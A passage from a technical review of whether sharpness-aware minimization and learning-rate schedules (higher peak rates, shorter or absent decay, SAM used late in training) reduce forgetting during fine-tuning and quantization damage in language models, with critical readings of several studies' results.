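Their measure also differs slightly from κ. Near the starting point, it equals ΔᵀHΔ divided by the overlap between the update and the pretraining gradient, whereas κ divides ΔᵀHΔ by the squared distance. A high value can mean that the loss curves strongly or that the update does little to improve predictions on web text, which is likely when the update comes mostly from mathematics. A good deal of the tenfold difference may therefore come from the slope term that Watts and colleagues drop.

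*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that flatness did not reliably rank fine-tuned models on their own task, but was more clearly linked to the general abilities they kept. It compared AdamW and Muon for fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on four business datasets and tested the eight resulting models on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Flatter models tended to score higher. The rank correlation with IFEval score was −0.71 for sharpness and only −0.36 for validation loss. On every dataset, the Muon model was 1.2 to 2.8 times flatter than the AdamW model and scored higher on IFEval, by 0.09 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

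Eight models are very few, and they are really four pairs that differ in their optimizer. A rank correlation this strong would turn up by chance about one time in twenty. Muon could preserve instruction-following for a reason unrelated to flatness, and the GPT-2 comparison by Geetika and colleagues showed that it doesn't always reduce forgetting.

In a larger set of runs from the same study, which varied the number of passes over the data, the correlation between sharpness and IFEval score was weaker, at −0.19 after accounting for loss. In these runs, flatter models tended to do worse on the task they were trained for.

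The study estimated the curvature of the loss on the new task's data at the fine-tuned weights, but the argument for SAM concerns the curvature of the pretraining loss at the base model's weights. A model could be flat by one measure and sharp by the other. The results fit the idea that flatter models keep more of their abilities, but they don't test what SAM does in pretraining.

### Could better representations explain it instead?

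Yang and Park, who traced differences in fine-tuning to each model's internal map of a set of cities, offer an explanation based on how far fine-tuning moves a model from its pretrained state. A model whose map already suits the new task can learn it without changing much. A model with a poor map can also fit the training examples, but it does so by reshaping what it learned in pretraining.

Their measurements give this some support. Across 276 of their models, those whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to generalize better to new combinations of cities (a correlation of −0.40). In the layers that carry the map, the best models' weights changed 5% to 15% less than those of typical models.

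Yang and Park also fine-tuned four models with a penalty on changes to the internal map. In one model, whose map suited the new task well, the penalty reduced the final error on an old task, estimating distances between cities, from 435 to 183 units. It made no difference to forgetting in the other three.

SAM might improve a model's representations as well as flatten its loss. Fine-tuning could then reach the same performance with a smaller change to the weights, and the model would forget less even if κ stayed the same. This could explain part of the gain on StarCoder. It can't explain why the SAM models also held up better against random noise, because better representations don't make the noise smaller. Yang and Park compared ten properties with fine-tuning results, but sharpness was not one of them, so their experiments don't show whether the models with good maps were also flatter.

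The differences in movement that they found would be too small to produce SAM's effect alone. Forgetting depends on the squared distance, so if κ stays the same, moving the weights 15% less lowers forgetting by about 28%. To cut forgetting by 80% through distance alone, the weights would have to move 55% less. The distances moved may differ more between SAM and AdamW models than between models that differ only in their seed, but the analysis by Watts and colleagues doesn't include the distances needed to check this.

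## Can the learning rate do the same job without SAM?

SAM computes a second gradient at every step to find flatter weights. The learning rate also affects how flat the final weights are, and changing it takes no extra computation. Watts and colleagues tried two such changes on their 60M models, a higher peak rate and a shorter annealing phase. Both reduced forgetting, even at settings that made the base model worse.

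### Why large steps can't settle in a narrow valley

Suppose a network has one weight, x, and its loss is L = ½·a·x², where a is the curvature. The slope at x is a·x, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new x = x − η·a·x = (1 − η·a)·x

Every step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. If this factor lies between −1 and 1, x shrinks toward the minimum at 0. If ηa is greater than 2, the factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. The weight can therefore settle only where

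a < 2/η

In the earlier example, the narrow valley has a curvature of 100 and the wide valley a curvature of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200, so the weight can settle in either valley. With a learning rate of 0.05, the limit is 40. The factor in the narrow valley is then 1 − 5 = −4, so a weight that starts 0.01 from the bottom moves to −0.04, then 0.16, then −0.64, and soon leaves the valley. In the wide valley the factor is 0.95, and the weight slowly settles.

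With many weights, the same limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. As Rofin and colleagues explain, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that this eigenvalue tends to grow during gradient descent until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime called the edge of stability.

The eigenvalue can hover around 2/η because valleys change width along their floors. Once the curvature passes 2/η, the weights bounce from wall to wall, and the walls slope down toward the wider part of the valley, as they do at SAM's raised points. The weights drift that way until the curvature falls below 2/η and the bouncing dies down. Further training then raises the curvature again.

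For AdamW, the rule holds only in a modified form. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?*, derive the limit for an optimizer that multiplies each weight's gradient by its own fixed factor. The limit is still 2/η, but it applies to the curvature after this rescaling:

largest eigenvalue of M^½·H·M^½ < 2/η

where M is the diagonal matrix of the factors. If the factor for a steep direction is 0.1, a curvature of 1,000 counts as only 100. The ordinary Hessian can therefore have eigenvalues well above 2/η without making AdamW unstable. AdamW's factors also change during training, and it averages past gradients, neither of which the derivation includes.

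Rofin and colleagues add that nobody has definitively shown that language models train at the edge of stability, since they are trained on random batches, usually with each text used only once. A limit on the largest eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee low curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. The theory is a reason to try higher learning rates, but it can't predict how much they will help.

### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

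The learning rate changes during pretraining according to a schedule. Most schedules begin with a warmup, in which the rate rises from zero to its peak. In a cosine schedule, it then falls along half a cosine wave:

η(t) = η_min + ½·(η_max − η_min)·(1 + cos(π·t/T))

Here t is the number of steps since warmup, T is the total number of steps after warmup, and η_max and η_min are the highest and lowest learning rates. If η_min is zero, the learning rate falls to half its peak at the midpoint of these T steps and to about 2% when 90% of them are done.

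A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Watts and colleagues lower it to 10% of the peak. If the decay takes up the last 10% of the run, the rate is still at its peak when the cosine schedule has fallen to 2% of its own.

### A higher peak and a shorter decay

Watts and colleagues pretrained 60M models on 192 billion tokens with five peak learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.003. With a cosine schedule, a peak rate of 0.0003 gave the best base model. But after fine-tuning on StarCoder, higher peak rates gave better frontiers, and the best came from 0.003, ten times as high. The pattern was the same with WSD schedules.

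The frontier uses the final pretraining loss, so this result already accounts for the worse base model. The advantage must shrink if the fine-tuning is very light, because a model that hardly changes keeps nearly the loss it started with.

Higher peak learning rates also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization and random noise, and they lowered the directional sharpness κ. The noise test is the stronger evidence that they flattened the loss, since larger weights alone could have lowered κ.

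The annealing experiment used a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) learning rate schedule and varied the length of the decay. The base model was best when the decay took up 20% of the run, or about 38 billion tokens. The frontier on StarCoder was best at 5%, or slightly under 10 billion tokens, and the trends were similar on the other datasets. After 4-bit quantization, a 10% decay gave a better model than a 20% decay.

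The best frontiers came from the highest peak learning rate and the shortest decay that Watts and colleagues tried, so more extreme settings might do better. They don't report a percentage for the reduction in forgetting, so we can't compare the size of these effects with SAM's 80%. Both experiments also cover only one model size and one token budget.

A developer can't raise the peak rate indefinitely, because training becomes unstable. Zhou and colleagues trained models of 93 and 170 million parameters with a warmup of only 16 steps. Near the end of the warmup, the loss jumped and then stalled for a while, and higher peak rates caused larger jumps. They trace this to the curvature, which is very high at the start of pretraining and then falls. Between peak rates of about 0.0005 and 0.004, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak rate, so a developer who raises the peak rate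 may also need a longer warmup.

### Leaving out the decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested removing the decay entirely, the extreme case of shortening it. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. One schedule kept the rate constant after warmup. The others (cosine, linear and WSD) lowered it to 10% of the peak or to zero. They then fine-tuned every model on the Tülu-3 instruction data, choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each.

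The experiments also included longer runs on 2 trillion tokens and runs with mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a selected data mixture. The table compares the constant learning rate with whichever decaying schedule did best on each measure.

| Model and training | Base model's loss | Base model's benchmark average | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
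| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens plus mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six settings, a constant learning rate gave a worse base model but a better fine-tuned one. The clearest comparison is between two 8B models trained at a constant rate until mid-training. The rate then stayed constant for one model and decayed to zero for the other. The model with the decayed rate scored 2.1 points higher before fine-tuning but 2.5 points lower afterward.

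The gains over the best decaying schedule are small, and a gain of 0.3 points could easily be noise. The scores also combine what a model learned in fine-tuning with what it kept from pretraining, so they don't measure forgetting directly. Yano and colleagues test instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge, and they add mathematics and reasoning in the versions with mid-training.

Flatness may not explain the whole gain either. A constant learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating, and decaying it lets them settle. If pretraining ends without a decay, the weights can settle during fine-tuning at a lower rate instead, on data closer to the final task. A model could benefit from this even if its loss were no flatter.

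### Does annealing make a model sharper?

Rofin and colleagues had found that sharpness rose in two models when their learning rates fell, but this was only a correlation. To test whether lowering the learning rate causes sharpness to rise, they trained a late checkpoint of SmolLM3-3B in two separate runs, each for another 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. One run kept the learning rate at 0.0002, while the other kept it there for 1,000 steps and then lowered it to zero over the next 1,000.

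Rofin and colleagues expected the decay to raise sharpness, but the two runs gave similar curves, and sharpness seemed to fall slightly in both. They suggest that 2,000 steps may have been too few, or that switching to a different pretraining dataset may have affected the result. They stopped there because the experiment had already taken more than 50 hours on four GPUs.

The result doesn't rule out the edge-of-stability explanation. A lower learning rate raises the limit on curvature, but training still has to move the weights to a sharper region, which could take more than 1,000 steps. However, the experiment doesn't support the claim that annealing causes sharpness.

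Yano and colleagues provide better evidence. They pretrained 1B models from scratch with different learning rate schedules and estimated the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, during training. The models whose learning rate decayed ended up about two to three times as sharp as the one whose rate stayed constant, on both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data. With WSD, sharpness rose during the decay phase. Sharper models also tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71, but this figure comes from only a handful of schedules.

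Zhou and colleagues offer another reason why a falling rate might lead to sharper minima. It depends on the noise that random batches add to the gradient. The strength of this noise, τ, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In their theory, training is most likely to end up in the valley with the lowest value of

F = floor of the valley + ½·τ·ln(a)

for a single weight with curvature a. With many weights, the determinant of the Hessian replaces a. In the example of the two valleys, suppose again that the narrow one is slightly deeper, with its floor at 2.95 instead of 3.00. If τ is 0.05, the theory gives the weight a 79% chance of being in the wide valley. If τ falls to 0.01, it has a 94% chance of being in the narrow one. Annealing lowers τ, so it favors the deeper valley even if that valley is sharper.

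The theory also predicts that multiplying the batch size by some number has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by that number. Zhou and colleagues compared three changes partway through training: cutting the rate to a sixteenth, making the batch 16 times as large, and cutting the rate to a quarter while making the batch four times as large. The loss curves were nearly identical. Cutting the rate to a quarter without changing the batch size gave a different curve.

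This supports the theory's account of the loss, but the evidence on flatness is weaker. Models trained with smaller batches had wider valleys, but they also trained on less data. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the smallest batches trained on about 10 billion tokens and the one with the largest on about 160 billion. Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining also makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights, so batch size may not explain the whole difference. The theory also assumes an extremely small learning rate and enough time for the weights to move between valleys.

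Zhou and colleagues recommend increasing the batch size late in pretraining to save data. If their theory is right, this could make a model more fragile in the same way annealing does. Developers who plan to fine-tune should check this before following the advice.

### High in pretraining, low in fine-tuning

A high learning rate might reduce forgetting only because it leaves the base model less fully trained. *Forgetting in Language Models* controlled for this by pretraining models with 6 million parameters on English at different learning rates until they all reached a loss of 3.2, then training them on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. The models pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less English, so the benefit doesn't require a worse base model.

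The fine-tuning learning rate had the opposite effect, with lower rates causing less forgetting. Rofin and colleagues found the same in four models with about 1 billion parameters, including OLMo-2 and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each model on Anthropic-HH at several rates and compared runs with equal training loss. The runs with higher rates scored lower on six general benchmarks, and their internal representations had moved further from the base model's.

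The researchers argue that the sharpness of the base model and the fine-tuning learning rate have similar effects, because both affect whether a step is too large. A developer who has to fine-tune a sharp model can therefore partly compensate by using a lower rate, but training takes longer. In the Spanish experiment, once the rate was low, halving it roughly doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

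Replay avoids this tradeoff. It reuses old training data during fine-tuning, either by mixing it into the batches or by penalizing changes in the model's predictions on it. With replay, the 6M model could train on Spanish at a high learning rate, and so learn it faster, without forgetting much English. Even with replay, a high learning rate in pretraining reduced forgetting.

*Forgetting in Language Models* shows that replay can use text written by the model itself instead of the original pretraining data. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that starts a document, the model wrote text resembling its pretraining data. Penalizing changes in its predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. This method is a strong alternative to both SAM and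 learning-rate changes because it works on existing models, though it adds computation to each fine-tuning run.

Replay worked less well when a model had little capacity left. With replay, a 6M-parameter model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without losing English, but one pretrained on about 17,000 couldn't. If a model has no capacity left for new knowledge, flattening its loss probably can't prevent forgetting either.

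### Choosing between SAM and the learning rate

Changing the learning rate takes less compute than SAM, but it makes the base model worse. The 0.127 increase in the 8B model's loss is substantial, given that the losses of all the 60M base models of Watts and colleagues were within 0.15 of one another. This matters if many people will use the base model as it is or change it only slightly.

With a WSD schedule, a developer can save two models from the same run, one before the learning rate decays and one after annealing, and release the first for fine-tuning and the second for direct use. Fine-tuning both would also take little compute and show whether annealing hurts that particular model.

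Nobody seems to have compared SAM with these learning-rate changes at equal compute. The workshop version of the paper by Watts and colleagues compares SAM with AdamW at equal compute, but AdamW uses the peak rate that is best for its base model. The 80% figure also relies on AdamW tuned this way. Since AdamW forgot less at higher rates, SAM's advantage would probably be smaller if AdamW were tuned to reduce forgetting. SAM might also do better at a higher rate, so a fair test would tune the rate for both.

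The closest comparison is in the workshop version, which tests 60M-parameter models with 4-bit quantization and random noise. AdamW with WSD and SAM with a cosine schedule both did better than AdamW with a cosine schedule, so a developer can get some of the robustness by changing only the schedule. Watts and colleagues don't say how much SAM gained over WSD, and the comparison is not at equal compute.

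The workshop version also tests Sharpness-Aware Warmup-stable Decay (SAWD), which uses a WSD schedule and applies SAM only during the decay. Watts and colleagues report that SAWD consistently did better than AdamW with either a WSD or a cosine schedule, both after fine-tuning and in the quantization and noise tests, so SAM helps even with a good schedule. But SAWD used the peak rates they had chosen for AdamW with a cosine schedule, so these results don't show whether SAM would still help at a rate ten times as high.

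## Is it enough to use SAM only at the end of pretraining?

SAM computes two gradients per step, so using it for a whole pretraining run roughly doubles the compute. Using it for only the last tenth of the run adds about 10%. This would be worthwhile if the end of training largely determines how flat the final weights are. The annealing experiments suggest that it does, since Watts and colleagues reduced forgetting just by shortening the learning rate's final decay. They then tested using SAM late in training, first in small models and then in the larger OLMo-2-1B.

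### Why late SAM might work

Experiments with image classifiers support using SAM only at the end of training. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with plain gradient descent and switched to SAM at different points, keeping the starting weights and the order of the images the same. One network, trained for 200 passes over a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, needed only one to five passes of SAM at the end to match the test error of a network trained with SAM throughout. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian also fell to about the same level.

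Reversing the order, with SAM for the first 80% of training and plain gradient descent for the rest, removed much of the benefit in both accuracy and flatness.

The single-weight example from the section on learning rates helps to explain this. In a valley with curvature a, gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only if a is below 2/η. Zhou, Wang and colleagues analyze a simplified SAM whose uphill step is ρ times the gradient, instead of always having length ρ. From a weight at x, this step leads to x + ρax, where the slope is a(1 + ρa)x. SAM can therefore settle only where

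a(1 + ρa) < 2/η

With η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05, gradient descent can settle in any valley with a curvature below 40, but SAM needs a curvature below 20. Suppose gradient descent has settled in a valley with a curvature of 30. After the switch to SAM, each step moves the weight to the other side of the bottom, 2.75 times as far away as before, so the weight leaves the bottom within a few steps. It stays inside the valley as long as the walls curve less higher up. While it bounces between the walls, it can drift along the floor to a flatter stretch and settle there.

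Zhou, Wang and colleagues prove versions of these steps under simplifying assumptions, and their trained classifiers behaved as predicted. The training loss jumped just after the switch to SAM. They also found no ridge of high loss between the weights gradient descent had reached and those SAM reached afterward, so both lay in the same valley.

The formula also suggests that annealing is a good time to use SAM. If the learning rate falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the limit on sharpness rises from 40 to 400 for gradient descent, but only from 20 to 80 for SAM. Annealing therefore lets ordinary training settle in much sharper places, most of which SAM rules out. Zhou, Wang and colleagues did not test this. They kept the learning rate constant late in training because a changing rate would have made it harder to compare sharpness fairly.

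These results may not carry over to language models. The classifiers see the same images hundreds of times and fit them almost perfectly, while a language model sees most of its text once. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images, which is weak evidence about forgetting. The networks most like a language model were small vision transformers, which have a similar architecture and started training with AdamW. Late SAM matched the accuracy of full SAM on these too, though the team could not measure their sharpness.

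### The last tenth of a small run

Watts and colleagues tested late SAM by pretraining two versions of the 60M model on 192 billion tokens with a WSD schedule. Both used AdamW until the learning rate began to fall. For the last 10% of the run, about 19 billion tokens, one stayed with AdamW and the other switched to SAM.

After fine-tuning on StarCoder, the version with late SAM forgot less at the same fine-tuning loss and reached a lower fine-tuning loss for the same forgetting. Its loss also rose less under 4-bit quantization, with the largest benefit at high token budgets.

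SAM's second gradient added about 10% to the computation, which would be enough to train with AdamW on about 19 billion more tokens. But at this model size, going from 96 billion to 192 billion tokens had already made the AdamW models worse after fine-tuning on StarCoder, so the extra tokens would probably not have let AdamW match SAM.

Watts and colleagues say that late SAM recovers much of the benefit of using SAM throughout, but they compare it only with AdamW and don't say what percentage it recovers. Their full SAM runs used a cosine schedule, so comparing those runs with late SAM would mix the effect of the schedule with that of the optimizer. The experiment shows that late SAM helps, but not how much benefit is lost by skipping SAM in the first 90% of pretraining.

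Part of the flattening may come from the schedule alone. In *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, Gai, Huang and Wu (2026) pretrained a modified Transformer with about 163 million parameters on roughly 15 billion tokens. With a cosine schedule, using SAM throughout lowered the Hessian trace per parameter from 0.142 × 10⁻³ to 0.062 × 10⁻³. Switching from cosine to WSD without SAM lowered it to 0.106 × 10⁻³, nearly half as large a drop, with no extra computation. The WSD model also had a slightly lower validation loss than the SAM model (2.924 against 2.940). Gai and colleagues describe using SAM only in the decay phase, the last sixth of training, which adds about 17% to the computation.

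### Mid-training OLMo-2-1B with SAM

For the larger test, Watts and colleagues started from a public checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, which the Allen Institute for AI had already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They ran only the mid-training stage, once with AdamW and once with SAM, on 50 billion tokens of Dolmino, a mixture that adds mathematics, instructions and reference works to filtered web text.

They kept most of the institute's original recipe, including its linear learning rate decay. To fit the runs on their GPUs, they halved the maximum sequence length to 2,048 tokens and doubled the number of sequences per batch. Each run took about 24,000 updates.

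The SAM model was trained on 4,050 billion tokens, including the original pretraining. SAM's second gradient takes about as much compute as processing another 50 billion tokens, or 1.2% of that total. But SAM still doubles the compute needed by someone who downloads the checkpoint and runs only the mid-training.

The two base models were nearly equal, with average scores of 43.2 for AdamW and 42.9 for SAM on ten benchmarks. Watts and colleagues then fine-tuned each on four datasets with up to 20 learning rates. They used about 80 million tokens of MetaMath and 50 million tokens each of StackMathQA, Tülu-3 and MusicPile. At equal fine-tuning loss, the average score fell less for the SAM model on three of them:

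| Fine-tuning dataset | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath | 31% |
| StackMathQA | 22% |
| Tülu-3 | 35% |

The paper contradicts itself about the fourth dataset, MusicPile. Its results section describes the SAM model as more robust "across all four datasets", but its conclusion says that SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on MusicPile and leaves this failure as a question for future work. The paper gives no percentage for MusicPile. The safer reading is that SAM helped on three of the four datasets.

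At 1 billion parameters, SAM reduces forgetting most on Tülu-3 and not at all on MusicPile. This is nearly the opposite of the small models' results, where SAM helped most on StarCoder and MusicPile and least on Tülu-3. Watts and colleagues had suggested that SAM helps more when the new data differs from web text, but that doesn't explain the results at 1 billion parameters.

The switch from web-text loss to benchmark scores might explain it. Training on music could make a model worse at predicting web pages without making it much worse at school science questions, in which case SAM would have little forgetting to prevent. Measuring the web-text loss of the fine-tuned 1B models would test this explanation.

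### Where the 40% in quantization comes from

Watts and colleagues also stored both base models with 4 bits per weight and report that SAM reduced the damage by 40%. Their published scores on each benchmark show where this figure comes from. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows and isn't in their paper.

| Benchmark | AdamW | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
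| MMLU | 44.3 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.4 | 45.6 | 47.1 | 46.8 |
| HellaSwag | 69.4 | 67.0 | 69.2 | 67.1 |
| Winogrande | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| Natural Questions | 20.9 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| DROP | 33.4 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| AGIEval | 34.8 | 33.8 | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.4 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| TriviaQA | 55.1 | 50.2 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
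| Average | 43.2 | 38.89 | 42.9 | 40.60 |
| Average without GSM8K | 43.12 | 40.81 | 42.99 | 41.20 |

Quantization lowered the AdamW model's average by 4.31 points, from 43.2 to 38.89. The SAM model ended at 40.60, 2.60 points below the same starting score. This drop is 40% smaller (1 − 2.60/4.31), as reported in the paper.

Summed over all ten benchmarks, the quantized SAM model scores 17.1 points more than the quantized AdamW model, and 13.6 of those points (80%) come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Quantization lowered the AdamW model's GSM8K score from 44.0 to 21.6, while the SAM model still scored 35.2.

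Without GSM8K, the AdamW model loses 2.31 points on average and the SAM model ends 1.92 points below the AdamW starting score, so the reduction is only 17%. It is 23% if the SAM model's fall is measured from its own starting score. These percentages are also calculated from the published scores, not reported by Watts and colleagues. On the nine benchmarks other than GSM8K, the quantized SAM model is ahead on six, level on two and behind on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic.

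GSM8K probably falls so far because a model has to write out several steps and get all of them right. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 85% of the time, it solves 44% of the problems. If quantization lowers that 85% to 74%, it solves 22%. Most of the other benchmarks need only a short or multiple-choice answer, so small errors don't accumulate in the same way.

That explains why GSM8K affects the average so much, but not why SAM protects it so much better than the other benchmarks. One possible reason is that the model learned much of this skill during mid-training, since Dolmino contains a lot of mathematics. In the SAM run, the model would then have learned it with SAM on. It probably learned most of the facts that TriviaQA tests much earlier, with AdamW.

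If this is right, late SAM mainly protects what a model learns late. This is possible because SAM in mid-training flattens the loss on the mid-training mixture, not on the 4 trillion tokens that came before. Late SAM might then be a poor substitute for full SAM for protecting older knowledge. Repeating the experiment with a mid-training mixture that contains no mathematics would show whether the GSM8K advantage disappears.

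### How firm are the 1B results?

The published configuration lists a single random seed, 42, so the comparison rests on one mid-training run per optimizer. The institute's own version of the model, trained with nearly the same recipe as the AdamW model, gives some idea of how much scores can vary. It averages 43.7 instead of 43.2 and scores 51.3 instead of 47.4 on ARC-Challenge. The shorter sequences may account for some of the difference, but a change in set-up that should hardly matter still moved the average by half a point. The 13.6-point gap on GSM8K is far larger than that, but the quantized SAM model's average lead on the other nine benchmarks is only 0.39 points.

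The fine-tuning percentages (31%, 22% and 35%) also depend on the one level of learning that Watts and colleagues chose for each dataset. A developer who wants more or less learning could see a different percentage, though Watts and colleagues publish the whole frontiers, which show the results at other levels.

A rise in the GSM8K score after fine-tuning on mathematics can also hide falls on the other nine benchmarks. This is a particular risk with MetaMath, because it consists of reworded and extended training problems from GSM8K and another mathematics dataset.

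Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models lose 3 points on each of the nine other benchmarks, while the AdamW model gains 5 points on GSM8K and the SAM model gains 15. The averages over all ten benchmarks then fall by 2.2 and 1.2 points. SAM would appear to reduce forgetting by 45%, although both models forgot the same amount. Comparing the models at equal fine-tuning loss makes such a large gap in learning less likely, but equal loss doesn't guarantee equal scores. StackMathQA and Tülu-3 also contain mathematics, so fine-tuning on them could cause the same problem. Watts and colleagues break down the scores by benchmark for quantization but not for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning averages that left out GSM8K would show whether SAM still reduces forgetting.

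They also kept the radius ρ at 0.05, a value chosen on much smaller models. With about 17 times as many weights, a step of the same length changes each weight by only about a quarter as much. A larger radius might make the 1B model forget less, or it might make the base model worse.

Holding the learning rate constant during mid-training is an alternative to SAM that adds no compute, but the SAM experiments did not compare the two. Yano and colleagues found that when the learning rate had already decayed in pretraining, holding it constant during mid-training gave better scores than decaying it again, both before and after fine-tuning. OLMo-2-1B was in a similar position, because its learning rate had fallen a long way before mid-training began. A constant rate with AdamW might have given it some of the same protection against forgetting, without the second gradient that SAM computes at each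 step.

### Cheaper schedules

*Temperon* (Mastromichalakis, 2026) recommends turning SAM on when the final decay of the learning rate begins, so that SAM covers the whole decay. For image models, the recipe also switches the base optimizer from plain gradient descent to Muon at that point. For language models, it only turns on SAM, which makes it almost the same as the recipe of Watts and colleagues.

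Mastromichalakis tested it on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, pretrained with Muon on 400 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The decay took up the last 30% of the run.

| Use of SAM | Validation loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.318 | 51 minutes |
| Throughout | 3.310 | 89 minutes |
| Last 30% only | 3.305 | 63 minutes |

Late SAM took 29% less time than full SAM, and the difference in loss between them was within the noise. This supports using SAM late with a falling learning rate, a case that the image experiments of Zhou, Wang and colleagues did not cover. But SAM barely helped in either form, so late use had little benefit to preserve. In another test, the model trained on the same 20 million tokens twenty times. Late and full SAM did equal harm there, with a loss of about 5.20 compared with 5.01 without SAM.

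*Temperon* measures the base model's loss but doesn't test fine-tuning or quantization after pretraining. Its GPT-2 experiment is also a single run with about 3 tokens per parameter, far below the point where overtraining becomes a problem. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about when SAM is worth the extra compute, but little about whether a late SAM phase prevents as much forgetting as using SAM throughout pretraining.

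Mastromichalakis also fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on four small tasks with five seeds each. The average score was 80.5 without SAM, 80.9 with SAM for the last 30% of steps and 79.5 with SAM throughout. When three of the tasks were tested again with a smaller radius, the advantage of late SAM over full SAM shrank on all three and vanished on one of them. Late SAM did better than full SAM here mostly because full SAM with the larger radius lowered scores.

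SAM can also run at every step without adding much training time. Geetika and colleagues built a version for Muon, called SOMA, that estimates the uphill direction from the previous step's gradient and a running average of earlier ones, so it needs only one new gradient per step. On GPT-2 it took about 3% longer than Muon alone, while versions that compute two gradients per step took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long. If SOMA protected a model from forgetting as well as ordinary SAM does, a developer would have much less reason to save SAM for the end.

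Their experiments also test late SAM, because they took finished GPT-2 and Pythia-70M models and continued pretraining them. They ran each optimizer with three seeds and then quantized the models to 4 bits. On Pythia-70M, quantization raised perplexity by 11.1% after further training with AdamW and by 10.5% after further training with AdamW and ordinary SAM. For Muon, SOMA lowered the rise from 11.0% to 10.6%. On GPT-2, neither ordinary SAM with AdamW nor SOMA with Muon made a noticeable difference.

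These gains are much smaller than the 40% in OLMo-2-1B, and several differences could be responsible. SAM had about 1,400 updates to find a flatter minimum for Pythia-70M and about 24,000 for OLMo-2-1B. Geetika and colleagues used a quantization method that adjusts to sample text, which may leave less damage for SAM to prevent. Perplexity also averages over all the text, so one fragile skill, such as the math tested by GSM8K, can't dominate it.

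The length of the SAM phase is the easiest of these to study. A developer could branch several runs from one checkpoint, use SAM for the last 1%, 5%, 10% or 30% of training, and fine-tune the resulting models on the same data. Zhou, Wang and colleagues varied the length this way for image classifiers, but none of the language-model studies here did so while measuring forgetting.

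## Do other studies of SAM in language models agree?

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with SAM a year before Watts and colleagues did. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, they reported that SAM usually made the models worse, even with twice the computation.

The study trained models with 24 million to 1.2 billion parameters, not counting embedding tables, on C4, a public collection of web text. In one set of runs, every model trained on about 1.3 billion tokens. In the other, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, following a rule of thumb. At the three smaller sizes, SAM ended with a loss 0.01 to 0.02 higher than AdamW in both sets. These gaps are small, but larger than the effect of changing the random seed, which moved the loss only in about the fourth decimal place. At 1.2 billion parameters, SAM became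 numerically unstable and the runs failed. When the team increased the radius ρ gradually in the shorter run, SAM finished with a loss of 3.08, the same as AdamW.

### Two ways to look flat

Singh and colleagues traced the problem to how SAM lowers sharpness. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Curvature in the loss can come from how the weights determine the scores or from how the scores determine the loss.

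A model with one weight w and only two possible tokens shows the difference. Let f(w) be the score of the right token relative to the wrong one, and p the probability that the model gives to the right token. The loss is −ln p, and its curvature is

p(1 − p)·f′(w)² + (p − 1)·f″(w)

where f′ is the slope of the score and f″ is the rate at which that slope changes. The term with p(1 − p) is the logit part. The term with f″ is the functional part, which depends on how strongly the function itself bends.

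Suppose f′ is 10. The logit part is 0.25 × 100 = 25 at p = 0.5 but only about 1 at p = 0.99, although the score depends just as steeply on the weight. It is also about 1 at p = 0.01, where the model is confident and wrong and its loss is 4.6. So a model can lower its measured sharpness just by giving more extreme probabilities, which Singh and colleagues call spurious sharpness minimization.

With many weights, the Hessian H is the sum of two matrices that correspond to these two parts, so SAM's main addition to the ordinary gradient, ρ·Hg/‖g‖, also splits in two. Singh and colleagues measured both pieces while training models with AdamW. In image classifiers, the pieces were similar in size for most of training, including on datasets chosen for having many labels. In language models, the logit piece made up almost all of the addition. The two pieces also tended to point in partly opposite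 directions, so reducing logit sharpness could even make the function bend more.

The formula suggests that SAM would push a language model toward overconfidence, but the team didn't report how confident their SAM models were.

### Functional-SAM and preconditioned SAM

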